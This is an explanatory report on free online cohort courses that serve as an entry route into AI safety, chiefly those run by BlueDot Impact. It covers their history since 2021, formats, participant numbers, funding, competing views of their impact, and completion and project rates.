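# Online cohort courses as a worldwide entry route into AI safety

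## What the online courses are and how they grew

Online cohort courses in AI safety are free and run on fixed dates. Participants read the same material and meet by video in small groups to discuss it. A facilitator leads each group's discussion, and there are few lectures. AI safety is the effort to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. AI governance covers the policies, institutions and agreements that shape how companies and governments develop and use these systems. Many of the organisations and researchers in both fields work in a few hubs, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and an online course gives people who live far from these hubs a way to start.

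The first of these courses ran in early 2021 for ten people. By late 2026, BlueDot Impact, the largest provider, reported on its *About us* page that more than 10,000 people had taken its courses.

### Scattered readings and a reading group that newcomers left

In 2020, someone who had read a popular book on the dangers of advanced AI and wanted to learn more was usually advised to talk to researchers and to read through the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The forum's posts weren't arranged for teaching, and beginners had no good way to tell important arguments from half-finished ideas or to know what a post assumed. In conversations, researchers spent hours explaining the same basics, and people who were afraid of looking foolish in front of an expert tended not to ask.

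Local discussion groups did not fill the gap. In Cambridge, England, the only regular AI safety activity was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers came, could not follow the discussion and did not return. Nobody had made it clear whether they needed to know machine learning. The group also served its regulars badly, because they had large gaps in their own knowledge and the more experienced ones kept having to repeat the same introductory concepts.

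In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, an organiser at EA Cambridge, discussed this with Richard Ngo, a Cambridge PhD student who had worked on safety at the AI company DeepMind, and Ngo offered to write a curriculum. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.) They wanted something like an onboarding course for the Cambridge reading group. It was named AGI Safety Fundamentals because it covered the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

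Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world signed up for a pilot of the curriculum, which ran from January to March 2021. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, each led five of them in seven weeks of discussion, partly to train them as facilitators for later rounds. Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and in late May EA Cambridge opened applications to anyone online. Erwan expected about 50 applications, but around 260 came in, perhaps partly because so many people were under pandemic lockdown. The organisers accepted 168 participants and recruited 28 facilitators, and most of these people lived outside the United Kingdom.

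Some people in the field doubted that the courses were a good idea. Researchers who had taught themselves from the source material suspected that any serious newcomer could do the same. Others worried that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers replied that even very capable people waste a lot of time assembling their own syllabus, and that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety. They conceded that these answers did not satisfy everyone.

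### One participant's summer in 2021

The organisers ranked everyone who won a place that July by prior knowledge of AI safety, expertise in machine learning and career stage. They put people of similar rank into pools of fifteen, added three facilitators to each pool and polled them all on their free hours. An algorithm then searched the replies for three weekly times that would suit three groups of five. The polling tool failed in India, where it offered people only one hour of the day to choose from instead of 24, so Erwan had to enter those answers by hand. Participants knew nothing of this process and received only an invitation to a private chat channel and a weekly calendar entry with a video link.

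The course opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo introducing machine learning to those with little or no background in it. Groups of about five participants and a facilitator then met weekly for seven 90-minute discussions. Each week's core reading took around two hours. Many participants skipped the written exercises because facilitators rarely brought them up.

Ngo released a new version of the syllabus that October and wrote, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, that the programme would probably be most useful to people with technical backgrounds. The first half covered what AGI might be and when it might come, how a system trained by machine learning could end up with goals nobody wanted, and how that could lead to disaster. The second half covered proposed remedies, with one week on training AI on human behaviour and judgements, one on splitting hard tasks into pieces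 small enough for a person to check, and one on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and more mathematical approaches. The last week of reading was on governance. In the summer round, participants interested in policy had swapped the final three weeks for a short governance reading list.

Besides the discussions, the course included five talks by AI safety researchers, which drew about 30 people each, and two online socials, which drew about ten. Participants who missed a session could ask to join another group that week, and finding them places took up much of the organisers' time. The schedule implied 3.5 hours of work a week, but those who filled in the survey at the end reported an average of 4.8.

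An optional project followed the seventh discussion. Participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a question they chose, then meet to discuss the results. Many said afterwards that they had wanted more time or more help. By the time of the project, some groups had no one left attending, while others thrived. Around 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions.

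The organisers ran groups instead of just publishing the reading list because a weekly meeting gives people a deadline for the reading and someone to argue with. In most cities, nobody else nearby was working on the subject.

### From EA Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

Governance soon got its own course, the *AI Governance Course*, with a first round planned for early 2022. According to its announcement, many people were interested in the field, but no introduction combined breadth, depth and careers information and could also take large numbers of participants. The course lasted 11 weeks and required two to four hours a week. It kept the format of readings, facilitated discussions, guest speakers and a four-week project.

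Demand grew faster than the organisers' capacity to handle it. Jamie B (2022), in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, gave the size of the first three rounds as 15, 230 and 520 participants, with 650 people already registering interest in the fourth. The first two figures are higher than the organisers' own earlier counts of ten and 168, and 230 is closer to the number who applied in summer 2021, so the figures are more reliable as evidence of growth than as exact headcounts. According to the same job advertisement, sorting people into groups took 80 hours of staff time a week for two or three weeks at the start of each round. With 500 participants, moving people who could not make their usual slot took another five to ten hours every week. The team could not run the course more often until software did this work.

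The organisers also expected a shortage of facilitators with the right expertise to limit the early 2022 round, and they appealed for applications. They offered each facilitator an optional £800 stipend so that people who knew the subject could take part whatever their finances.

The team left EA Cambridge to concentrate on the courses and founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. Its first alignment round under the new name ran from February to April 2023 and was much like the old one. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, at about four hours a week so that people could keep working or studying.

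The way the course was run changed more than the course itself. According to BlueDot Impact's later account, at the start of 2023 the material was on a static web page, nobody tracked attendance properly, and moving a student to another group took a staff member five to ten minutes. By the end of the year the team had built its own course website, a video system that recorded attendance, and a tool that let students switch groups themselves. It could now launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, with no more staff than before. It also began hiring Teaching Fellows, facilitators on short contracts who each lead five to ten groups, whereas most facilitators in 2021 had led one. At the current size of about eight people per group, one Teaching Fellow can lead discussions for 40 to 80 participants.

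In 2025 BlueDot Impact rebuilt its courses a second time, changing the content. It traced the change to December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model whose scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning surprised even specialists. Staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and decided that their courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. They organised the new ones around "defence in depth", the engineering principle that a dangerous system should have several independent safeguards in case one fails. For AI, these layers range from preventing the training of dangerous models, to detecting and constraining what models do, to making society better able to withstand an attack. The courses were now for a wider range of people, because alignment researchers are useful in one or two of those layers, while others require treaty negotiators, cybersecurity specialists or economists.

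### The courses in late 2026

BlueDot Impact now runs four cohort courses. It said in November 2026 that most people begin with AGI Strategy and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. BlueDot's earlier *Intro to Transformative AI*, a five-day course with 20 places, was a forerunner of the intensive version. Complete beginners can also take a 90-minute introduction on their own.

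AGI Strategy is the broadest of the four. Participants look at how fast AI is advancing, what drives the companies and governments involved, which dangers seem most serious and what people have proposed to do about them. By the end each participant should have an opinion on these questions and a concrete next step. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is open to people of any background, and recent groups have included teachers and lawyers as well as engineers. Set beside the course of summer 2021, it has changed shape more than size:

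| | AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | AGI Strategy, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 weeks of discussions | 5 weeks, or 5 consecutive days |
| Each unit | About 2 hours of reading, 90-minute discussion | 3 hours of reading and writing, 2-hour discussion |
| Group | About 5, plus facilitator | About 8, plus facilitator |
| Total | About 25 hours, plus an optional 10-hour project | 25 hours |
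| Main subject | Technical alignment, with some governance | Risks and strategy across the field |

The total for 2021 is the planned weekly hours multiplied by seven. The workload of the core course has hardly changed in five years, but someone who can free up a week can now finish it in five days.

The technical material that once made up most of the course has moved into one of the specialist options, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. It covers how developers use human feedback to train models, how researchers examine the inside of a network, how testers look for dangerous abilities, and how to keep a model under control even if its goals are bad. Participants need to know roughly how a language model learns, and BlueDot offers a two-hour self-paced course for those who do not. The project has become a separate programme, the Project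 Sprint, which people can apply for after finishing the technical course. BlueDot Impact has described it as 30 hours of work on a contribution to safety research or engineering, with weekly mentoring from an expert. The sprint has three times the hours of the 2021 project and provides the guidance that participants then said they lacked.

The governance course, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, is the longest, at around 40 hours over six units. Each unit has four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour group discussion led by a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance. The course covers the most capable AI systems and what governments and international bodies might do about them, but not corporate compliance or companies' internal rules on using AI. Many of its examples come from the United States, with others from Britain, the European Union and China.

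Biosecurity, the fourth course, is about preventing, detecting and responding to pandemics, including attacks that AI makes easier. BlueDot earlier listed it as a 30-hour course requiring no background in biology. The 2025 plan had "defensive engineering", for people who build protective infrastructure, as the fourth foundational course, but BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) lists biosecurity instead. BlueDot's totals for people trained usually include biosecurity, which affects the figures that follow.

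### How many people have taken part

BlueDot Impact has published running totals as it has grown, but they do not all measure the same thing. It later reported that, by the end of 2023, over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. It separately mentioned the 100 medical, public-health and biology professionals who had joined its biosecurity pilot. The next figure, 3,500 people trained in 110 countries, comes from an undated notice about merging its AI safety and biosecurity websites. This figure appears to cover both subjects, and BlueDot's own history lists it under 2024. In 2025 BlueDot counted about 5,000 people across technical safety, AI policy and biosecurity. In November 2026 it advertised more than 10,000 alumni, and by 4 December it was citing both 10,000 or more alumni and 12,000 people trained.

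Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. BlueDot Impact's own history lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024. If those are yearly intakes, they add up to 1,300 by the end of 2023, but BlueDot reported 2,000 graduates at the time. If they are running totals, the gap is wider. Yearly intakes would fit the later count of about 5,000, since the three figures add up to 4,800. But the 3,500 people in 110 countries would then be a single year's intake, and BlueDot's statement that it had "grown to" that number suggests a running total.

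The wording also shifts, from people who "graduated" to people BlueDot "trained" to people who have "taken" a course. "Alumni" here means everyone the provider counts as trained, which may include people who dropped out. BlueDot also encourages people to take a second course after AGI Strategy, so a count of places filled would be higher than a count of individuals. This may be why both 10,000 and 12,000 appear.

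The growth is still clear. A round in summer 2021 took 168 people, and the total has at least doubled since 2025 on any reading of the figures. But a percentage of "BlueDot alumni" could use quite different denominators depending on the year, and no total since the 2,000 of 2023 counts only people trained in AI safety.

### Who pays for the courses

Participants pay nothing, so the money comes from donors. In 2022 the alignment course cost £440 per student to run. The organisers had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. The main funder on record is Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker that has given BlueDot general support several times since July 2023.

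Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists the August 2024 grant to BlueDot Impact as $2,468,511 over two years in *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024). The original award was about twice as large. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) gave it as £3,867,018, or roughly $4.98 million, and the funder reduced the amount in February 2025. BlueDot's own history still lists $5 million for 2024, which matches the original award.

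The 2025 grant was $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures. That is about seven times as much per year as the revised 2024 grant. The two grants total $28.1 million.

BlueDot Impact had five staff and had raised $34 million since 2022 when it published *Startup studio*, an undated call for people to found new organisations. By late 2026, it reported $71 million in funding and a team of 20, which it planned to expand to 50 within a year. It had also moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco. BlueDot now also uses its funding to run in-person programmes for people who have already decided to enter the field, and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. Dividing its total funding by its number of alumni would therefore overstate the cost of a place on a course.

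### Other providers

BlueDot lets other groups reuse its curricula without asking if they credit it and do not present the result as a BlueDot course. At the end of 2023, it estimated that more than 100 local groups were doing so. It is unclear whether its totals include people who study in these groups. Some groups also still use the original name. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week, student-run reading group with no work outside the weekly meetings. It also has a virtual version in the summer.

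Other organisations teach online from their own material. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and built a free course on it. The center reported 240 participants in 2024. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, by staff member Edson, advertised a later round to political scientists and international relations specialists. That round ran fully online from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026, at about five hours a week.

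In AI Safety Collab, a project of the European organisation ENAIS, local groups find the participants and a central team handles applications, timetables and facilitator training. This spares small groups most of the administration. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* also promised help to groups that had no facilitators. For the round of January to March 2026, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) announced an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten, and said the organisers could not afford to pay facilitators. The organisers' prospectus for a newer course, the *Better Futures Fellowship*, reports more than 1,000 participants from 2,361 applicants over 11 rounds of various AI safety courses.

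The readings for that winter round came from the AI Safety Atlas, an open textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. CeSIA's list of courses that use the book includes AI Safety Collab and a programme in Hungary. Both have eight weeks of study and an optional four-week project, close to the format that BlueDot has since dropped. AI Safety South Africa's alignment and governance courses of June 2025 lasted 12 weeks each, and participants could join online or meet in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg or Pretoria.

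## Four views of what the courses achieve

People who run these courses, or who train and hire people at later stages, hold four views of what the courses achieve. The first is that the courses are the main way into AI safety and should grow quickly. The second is that most participants were already heading for the field. The third is that there are plenty of beginners but too few supervisors and jobs, and the fourth is that the courses are valuable mainly for graduates who never become researchers.

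The same person can hold more than one of these views. Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder of BlueDot Impact who ran the courses, supported two of them in a single 2024 essay. BlueDot's own case for the courses has also changed as the field has grown.

### The main way into the field

BlueDot Impact argues for growth because it thinks too few people work on AI safety. In its call for founders, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked on AI safety full-time and said the number had to reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. In October 2026, BlueDot quoted Dewi Erwan, now its chief executive, as putting the workforce at "something like two to three thousand people".

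BlueDot also assumes that many people who could do AI safety work have never seriously considered it, and that a course can reach them at low cost. Its theory of change is to find people, then motivate and equip them, then connect them to openings.

The courses are part-time because BlueDot Impact expects the most able people to have demanding jobs already. The reading and discussion motivate and equip participants, and near the end they consider what they could do next. BlueDot introduces the best participants to experts and shares data about participants with organisations that are hiring. In 2024 those organisations included the AI company Anthropic, the research centre Constellation and GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. BlueDot accepts that motivating and equipping people is not enough, since a course has an impact only if its alumni then act.

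If the three steps work, the financial argument for teaching more people is good. In a 2024 appeal for donations, BlueDot Impact expected the cost per student to fall from £1,200 to £550 in a year while the number of students rose from 800 to about 3,000. Even if only a small share of the extra students changed careers, each change might cost donors little compared with a salary. BlueDot supported the appeal with a follow-up of its early 2022 participants, 37% of whom it counted in AI safety roles two years later.

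Other organisations are also investing in growth. Kairos, founded in mid-2024 to bring more talented people into AI safety, has raised $50 million. It supports university groups and runs a large research training programme.

The 2030 target far exceeds anything the courses have achieved. To grow from 3,000 people in October 2026 to 100,000 by the end of 2030, the field would have to more than double every year. If the courses supplied all the newcomers and 37% of participants took AI safety jobs, BlueDot would have to teach about 260,000 people. It reports having trained more than 10,000 so far. The target is also an estimate of how many people the problem requires, not a forecast of how many jobs there will be.

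BlueDot Impact makes a more modest claim about the field as it is now, calling its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". It reports that hundreds of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. In a field of two to three thousand, "hundreds" could mean a tenth of the workforce or nearly half, and some of those people may have had such jobs before they took a course. The claim could be true, but establishing it would also require a count of people who entered by other routes.

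BlueDot has also changed whom it most wants to reach. In the 2024 appeal, it wanted to train influential people in government and industry who could use what they learned in their existing jobs. By late 2026, it described its aim as finding people who could help and supporting them to work full-time on the most important problems. A minister's adviser who finishes a course and stays in post meets the 2024 aim but doesn't add to the full-time workforce.

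### People already on their way

People sign up for an AI safety course because the subject already interests them. Bernardi wrote that most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about it before they applied, and that a course is a poor way to create interest. Bernardi also partly agreed with the early sceptics who favoured self-teaching, finding it plausible that someone willing to work through the original sources alone was likely to become a successful researcher.

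A provider that counts its graduates in AI safety jobs may be counting people who would have got those jobs anyway. This is a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who applied or won a place rather than from the course. Donors want to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the course. Bernardi concluded that a provider will never know which of its graduates' later steps the course caused.

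Better recruitment makes it harder to tell how much a course contributes to its participants' later success. BlueDot Impact argued for recruiting experienced entrepreneurs on the grounds that past success is the best predictor of future success. If that is right, the participants who achieve most are often the ones who would have done well without BlueDot. A provider that gets better at choosing people will report more impressive careers even if its teaching stays the same.

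Bernardi's conclusion is about what a provider can know about its courses' effects. Bernardi did not claim that the courses change little, and the same essay describes education as essential to building a field. A provider that turns people away could get evidence of its effects by comparing what later happened to applicants who scored just below the cutoff with what happened to those it only just accepted. By 2026, none of 17 AI safety training programmes, including BlueDot's, had published such a comparison.

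People who run training programmes reply that helping someone enter the field sooner is valuable even if that person would have entered eventually. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, has argued that its main goal is to speed up entry in this way. Kidd expects AGI within a few years and therefore thinks every intake matters.

The value of acceleration depends heavily on how much time is left. Suppose a course gets someone into the field after one year instead of two. If only the next four years matter, that person works for three of them instead of two, which is 50% more. If the next 30 years matter, they work for 29 instead of 28, which is less than 4% more. So someone who expects advanced AI very soon can accept nearly everything Bernardi wrote about motivation and still think the courses are worth paying for.

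Some participants in the summer 2021 course said it sped up what they already expected to do. One thought they would probably have read most of the material eventually, but that the course had brought the most valuable parts forward by months or years. Another expected that, without the course, they would have spent a further year or two reading papers occasionally, with less idea of which ones mattered. A third already intended to leave a job to spend more time on AI safety, and the course made it easier to start planning for that.

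These quotations are people's guesses about what would have happened without the course, and the organisers picked them from the 83 feedback forms that the 168 participants had returned by mid-November. They make acceleration plausible but don't show how common it was.

### A shortage further along

Arriving sooner helps only if someone has a job for the newcomer, or at least the time to supervise them. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can mentor junior ones. Organisations therefore hire very selectively, and promising candidates can't get in. MATS added that AI automation is making this worse by raising the standard of work a person has to offer.

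If a shortage of supervisors limits the field, more beginners add little. An organisation that can supervise two new researchers will hire two whether 50 or 500 people apply. The extra applicants might raise the standard of those it hires, but the gain is small if it already had excellent candidates.

Junior research jobs already have many candidates. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, which draws on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, reports that more than 20 research fellowships have opened in the past few years. These are temporary posts for guided research, and the article forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one in 2026. That is close to BlueDot's estimate of the whole field's workforce, although some people may complete more than one fellowship and others may already have jobs. Someone whose only preparation is a 30-hour course competes with these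 fellows for junior research jobs, and may not be able to get a fellowship first because many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

People who try to enter AI safety and fail can lose a lot of time and income. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. A senior professional went through eight selection stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and other preparation.

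Most of the interviewees had responded to an earlier article on the same subject, so they may have had more trouble than is typical. They were also not a sample of course graduates. Still, their experience makes it harder to assume that able people will find work once they understand the problem. Some vacancies they might have filled stayed open for months, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person.

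This evidence does not make a case for closing the introductory courses. MATS and Kairos run training programmes themselves, and the remedies they propose include other kinds of training. The shortage is also uneven. Senior people in the field find it hardest to hire founders and generalists, meaning people who can manage staff, run projects or assess grants. Only about seven fellowships, with around 300 places in 2026, train people for work outside research. A course that attracts lawyers, managers and civil servants might therefore help more than one that attracts another thousand would-be researchers.

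But besides attracting experienced people, organisations have to recognise what they can do. Several people in AI safety had told one public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid for the work. The specialist replied that public-health staff constantly deal with new problems and incomplete information. Interviewees with long careers in product management similarly said that organisations could not work out how to use their skills.

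BlueDot has accepted some of these points. A headline in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) reports that more than ten AI safety organisations most need "people who can hit the ground running", and it is hard to promise that someone can do that after a short course. Besides its in-person programmes and grants, BlueDot now encourages people to create work that does not exist yet. When it launched AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund, it attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier or current ventures. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from the open jobs.

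This answers the objection for people who can start an organisation or win a grant, but anyone who needs a salary and a manager still has to find an employer.

### Benefits beyond research careers

Most people who make decisions about AI will never work in AI safety. In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot Impact argued that governments pay too little to attract the best specialists and give their staff poor training or none. It added that technology companies attract very able people, but competition pushes these companies to move fast and cut corners. If officials and company staff understood the risks better, they might make better decisions without changing jobs. On this view, the courses can be worth running even if few graduates become researchers.

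Bernardi argues more broadly that a field forms when people think about a problem within roughly the same framework, and that a course gives them one. A course also lets outsiders find and criticise the field's main ideas. Course designers, in turn, learn what still needs to be written. Bernardi's team often found that no paper explained an idea they wanted to teach.

Bernardi's evidence was mostly first-hand observation. People regularly told the team that the courses had improved the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations. Bernardi also thought the courses had helped policymakers catch up on AI governance. A course organiser could reasonably notice these things, but is also more likely to hear from people who are pleased.

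Local groups also reuse BlueDot Impact's material, so it reaches people BlueDot never teaches. In 2024 BlueDot said these groups included student groups at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. Their organisers spent hundreds of hours on administration and often used old versions of the syllabus. BlueDot planned to share its software so that organisers could spend more time finding participants and adapting the course to local needs.

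AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* teaches BlueDot's curriculum in person to groups of 10 to 12, over five Monday evenings in November and December 2026, in English or French depending on demand. It is for students and for professionals in any field who wonder whether their experience could be useful. AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course* is also for people in law, diplomacy, economics or journalism who want to make informed judgements about the subject. Both courses can be useful to people who don't want a new career. A group that meets in one city can also keep meeting after the last session, which is harder for an online group of eight people spread across several time zones.

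BlueDot's success can make it harder to build local groups. People who propose a course for their own group often hear the question "Why not just send people to BlueDot?" The question is sensible if the only aim is to teach the syllabus. But sending everyone to a central online course may leave a city with several graduates who have never met, which is a drawback if local groups matter in themselves.

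A course can also help someone decide not to enter the field. One participant in summer 2021 had considered AI safety work on and off for five years, and finished the course much more certain that it was not the right career, at least for now, though still interested in following the subject. A provider that counts only new AI safety workers would miss this result, but 25 to 40 hours of study can settle a question that might otherwise take years of indecision or hundreds of hours of applications. BlueDot Impact tells applicants who are undecided about their direction that "Figuring that out is the work," and makes the search for a suitable one part of AGI Strategy.

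I find this case persuasive as far as it goes, but it is too easy to satisfy, because it counts a graduate as a success whether they join the field, stay in government or decide to do something else. Bernardi suggested a partial remedy of specifying a course's aim and then measuring whether the course achieves it. If the aim is to inform officials, a provider could test what they know before and after the course, and later ask which decisions they handled differently. If the aim is to start local groups, a provider could count the groups still meeting a year later.

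### Many people or the most promising few

The organisers of the 2021 course left open whether to teach many people or only the most promising. The answer depends on how much the benefits vary from person to person.

If a few exceptional people account for most of what a course achieves, a provider should choose participants carefully and give them its best facilitators. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, roughly expects the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Offering the other 12 places still makes sense because nobody can tell in advance exactly who the best three will be, and because teaching 15 people costs less per person than teaching three.

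That uncertainty is a reason to offer places generously. The 2021 application form asked open-ended questions, which some applicants answered in a sentence and others at length. The organisers thought they had probably rejected good people for writing too little. Favouring the strongest candidates also has a drawback, because they are the most likely to enter the field without help. More of what a less obvious candidate achieves may be due to the course, even if the total is smaller.

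The case for teaching many people is even stronger if the benefits come from informed officials and active local groups, because those officials and groups are widely spread. Even then, teaching more people has limits, because good facilitators are scarce and every participant who wants a research job adds to the competition for one.

BlueDot Impact teaches large numbers of people through its online courses, and a smaller group then gets grants, introductions and places on in-person programmes. By early 2024 it was already giving priority to helping its top students find opportunities after they graduated. The courses are therefore partly a way to find promising people, so their value depends on how well BlueDot recognises ability as well as how well it teaches.

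### Five questions that separate the views

Much of the disagreement is about facts. How many people finish a course, and what counts as finishing, matters because a course can hardly have its intended effect on people who leave after a week. Who the participants are matters just as much. A course full of people who already know researchers in London or San Francisco achieves something different from one that reaches civil servants in countries with no AI safety organisations.

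The other three questions concern what happens after the course: how many participants go on to work in the field, how much of that the course caused, and whether employers need what it teaches. The answers can be quite different. Many graduates might get jobs they would have got anyway, or a course might change people's plans completely but no one might hire them.

The table gives the answer that would best support each view.

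| Question | The main way in | Already on their way | A shortage further along | Benefits beyond research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many finish? | Most, even as the courses grow | Mainly people with a strong earlier interest | Enough to add to the competition for jobs | Most, including people with no plan to change career |
| Who takes part? | Able people whom the field had not reached | People already reading about AI safety or in contact with the field | Mostly beginners who want research jobs | Officials, other professionals and local organisers |
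| How many go on to work in the field? | A substantial share, in recent rounds as well as early ones | Possibly many, but no more than would have done so anyway | Few recent graduates, with many still applying | A small share is acceptable |
| How much did the course cause? | Many new careers, or much earlier starts | Little beyond some acceleration | Little, because equally good people would have filled the jobs | Better decisions, new local groups or a well-founded choice to stay out |
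| Do employers need what it teaches? | Yes, or graduates can create useful work themselves | Either answer is compatible | They mainly need experience that a short course can't supply | Employers outside the field benefit from informed staff |

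## How many participants finish, and what counts as finishing

A single course can have several completion rates. In March 2024 BlueDot Impact started an alignment course with an icebreaker, seven weekly discussions and four weekly project sessions. BlueDot's software recorded who joined each call. Jones (2024), the staff member who worked on the curriculum, reported in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 93% of people with a confirmed place attended the icebreaker.

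Attendance then fell, slowly at first. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 74% of participants attended the last discussion, 54% the first project session and 39% the last project session. About 36% submitted a project. BlueDot could accurately have given its completion rate as 74%, counting everyone who attended the last discussion, or as 36%, counting only those who submitted a project.

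Counting only people who came nearly every week gives a lower figure still. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, classed participants as "highly engaged" if they missed at most one session, and about 30% qualified. This figure is probably too low, because BlueDot recorded an absence whenever someone missed their own group's meeting, even if they joined another group that week. Jones also gave an average drop-out rate of 17%, well below the 26% who missed the last discussion. The difference presumably includes people who stopped coming without telling anyone and people who were busy that week.

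### The published rates

Few providers publish completion figures. The table includes BlueDot's 2023 biosecurity course on pandemics because it had the same format as that year's alignment course and better attendance records.

| Course | Finished the discussions | Test | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | 71% (about 120 of 168) | Attended at least three quarters of discussions | No rate published |
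| BlueDot alignment, February 2023 | 44% (estimate) | Attended last discussion | 17% |
| BlueDot pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | Attended last discussion | 25% |
| BlueDot alignment, March 2024 | 71% or 74% | Attended last discussion | 36% |
| BlueDot alignment, June 2024 | 67% | Attended last discussion | 50% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 48% (30 of 63) | "Successful" completion, undefined | Fewer than 5 people |
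| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 63% (38 of 60) | Completion, undefined | 2 people |

The March 2024 course has two attendance figures because Jones gave 74% in July and 71% in October without explaining the change. The 2021 figure measures something different from the rest of the column. There were seven discussions, so attending three quarters of them meant attending at least six, which someone could do and still miss the last one.

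The 2023 alignment figures are the least reliable. They date from before BlueDot Impact tracked attendance properly, so some of the apparent improvement from 44% to 74% may reflect better record-keeping. The projects also differed. BlueDot Impact says that those in early 2023 were more about career planning than research, and that it ran that part of the course badly. It also called them its first attempt at projects, although the 2021 course had offered an optional one.

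The completion rate of AIS Collab Germany, a mostly online programme for students and professionals, depends heavily on who is counted. In winter 2023 it had 118 applicants and confirmed places for at least 95% of them, but 55 people never came to a session. The 30 who completed were 48% of those who came at least once and 25% of those who applied. In summer 2024, the 38 who completed were 63% of active participants and 46% of the 82 people accepted. In both rounds more people completed than attended in the final week, so completion must not have required attending that week.

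BlueDot's percentages are of "participants", which may or may not include people who never attended. Jones's average attendance figures do include them, which suggests that the percentages do too. If so, the four-point gap between BlueDot's 67% for June 2024 and AIS Collab Germany's 63% for the same summer understates how much better BlueDot's result was.

### What a certificate required

Participants in the March 2024 alignment course could earn a certificate without doing a project. They qualified either by attending almost all of the discussions or by attending most of them and submitting a project that graders rated moderate or high in quality.

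BlueDot's April 2024 *AI Governance Course* had a different rule. According to its page, participants would receive a certificate of completion after submitting a project. An employer could not assume that two BlueDot certificates from the same few months meant the same thing.

BlueDot settled the alignment rule late, after participants had started asking about it. Jones thought announcing it earlier might have motivated people to keep going. BlueDot did not publish the number of certificates it awarded. The attendance figures don't allow a good estimate, because "almost all" and "most" could each mean several different numbers in a course of seven discussions.

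### How many produced good work

Submitting a project is harder than attending a call. But participants could submit anything from an explanatory article to a machine-learning experiment, and some submissions were weak, so BlueDot had every project graded low, moderate or high in quality. To get the top grade, a bar Jones called "genuinely quite high", a project had to be new, clearly communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to other people.

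In March 2024, 36% of participants submitted a project and graders rated 42% of the submissions high-quality, so 15% of all participants produced high-quality work. In the following round, 50% submitted and 56% of submissions got the top grade, which is 28% of all participants (Jones 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). The share of participants who produced good work thus nearly doubled, while the share who attended the last discussion fell slightly.

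About half of the gain came from the higher submission rate. If 50% had submitted in June but graders had rated only 42% of the projects highly, as in March, the result would have been 21%. The other seven points came from higher grades, which are harder to interpret because the graders changed and may have had a different idea of "high". For March, BlueDot used its own staff, some of its facilitators and people it knew. For June, it advertised for judges and tested them on a sample project before taking them on. The June judges scored each project from one to five for communication, relevance and research quality, with research quality counting double, and also put it in one of the three quality bands.

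Project counts also miss some people who got a lot out of the course. One participant in national security did a project at work and could not share it. Others in senior government or think-tank jobs skipped the project because they were already doing similar work. These are anecdotes, but they are a reason not to assume the course was wasted on the 64% who submitted nothing in March.

### Finding a time and keeping a group together

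As in 2021, an algorithm grouped people by their free hours. By 2024, people also confirmed their places by entering those hours. Some applicants entered one-hour slots, although sessions lasted two hours. Others had so few free hours, or sent them so late, that BlueDot struggled to place them.

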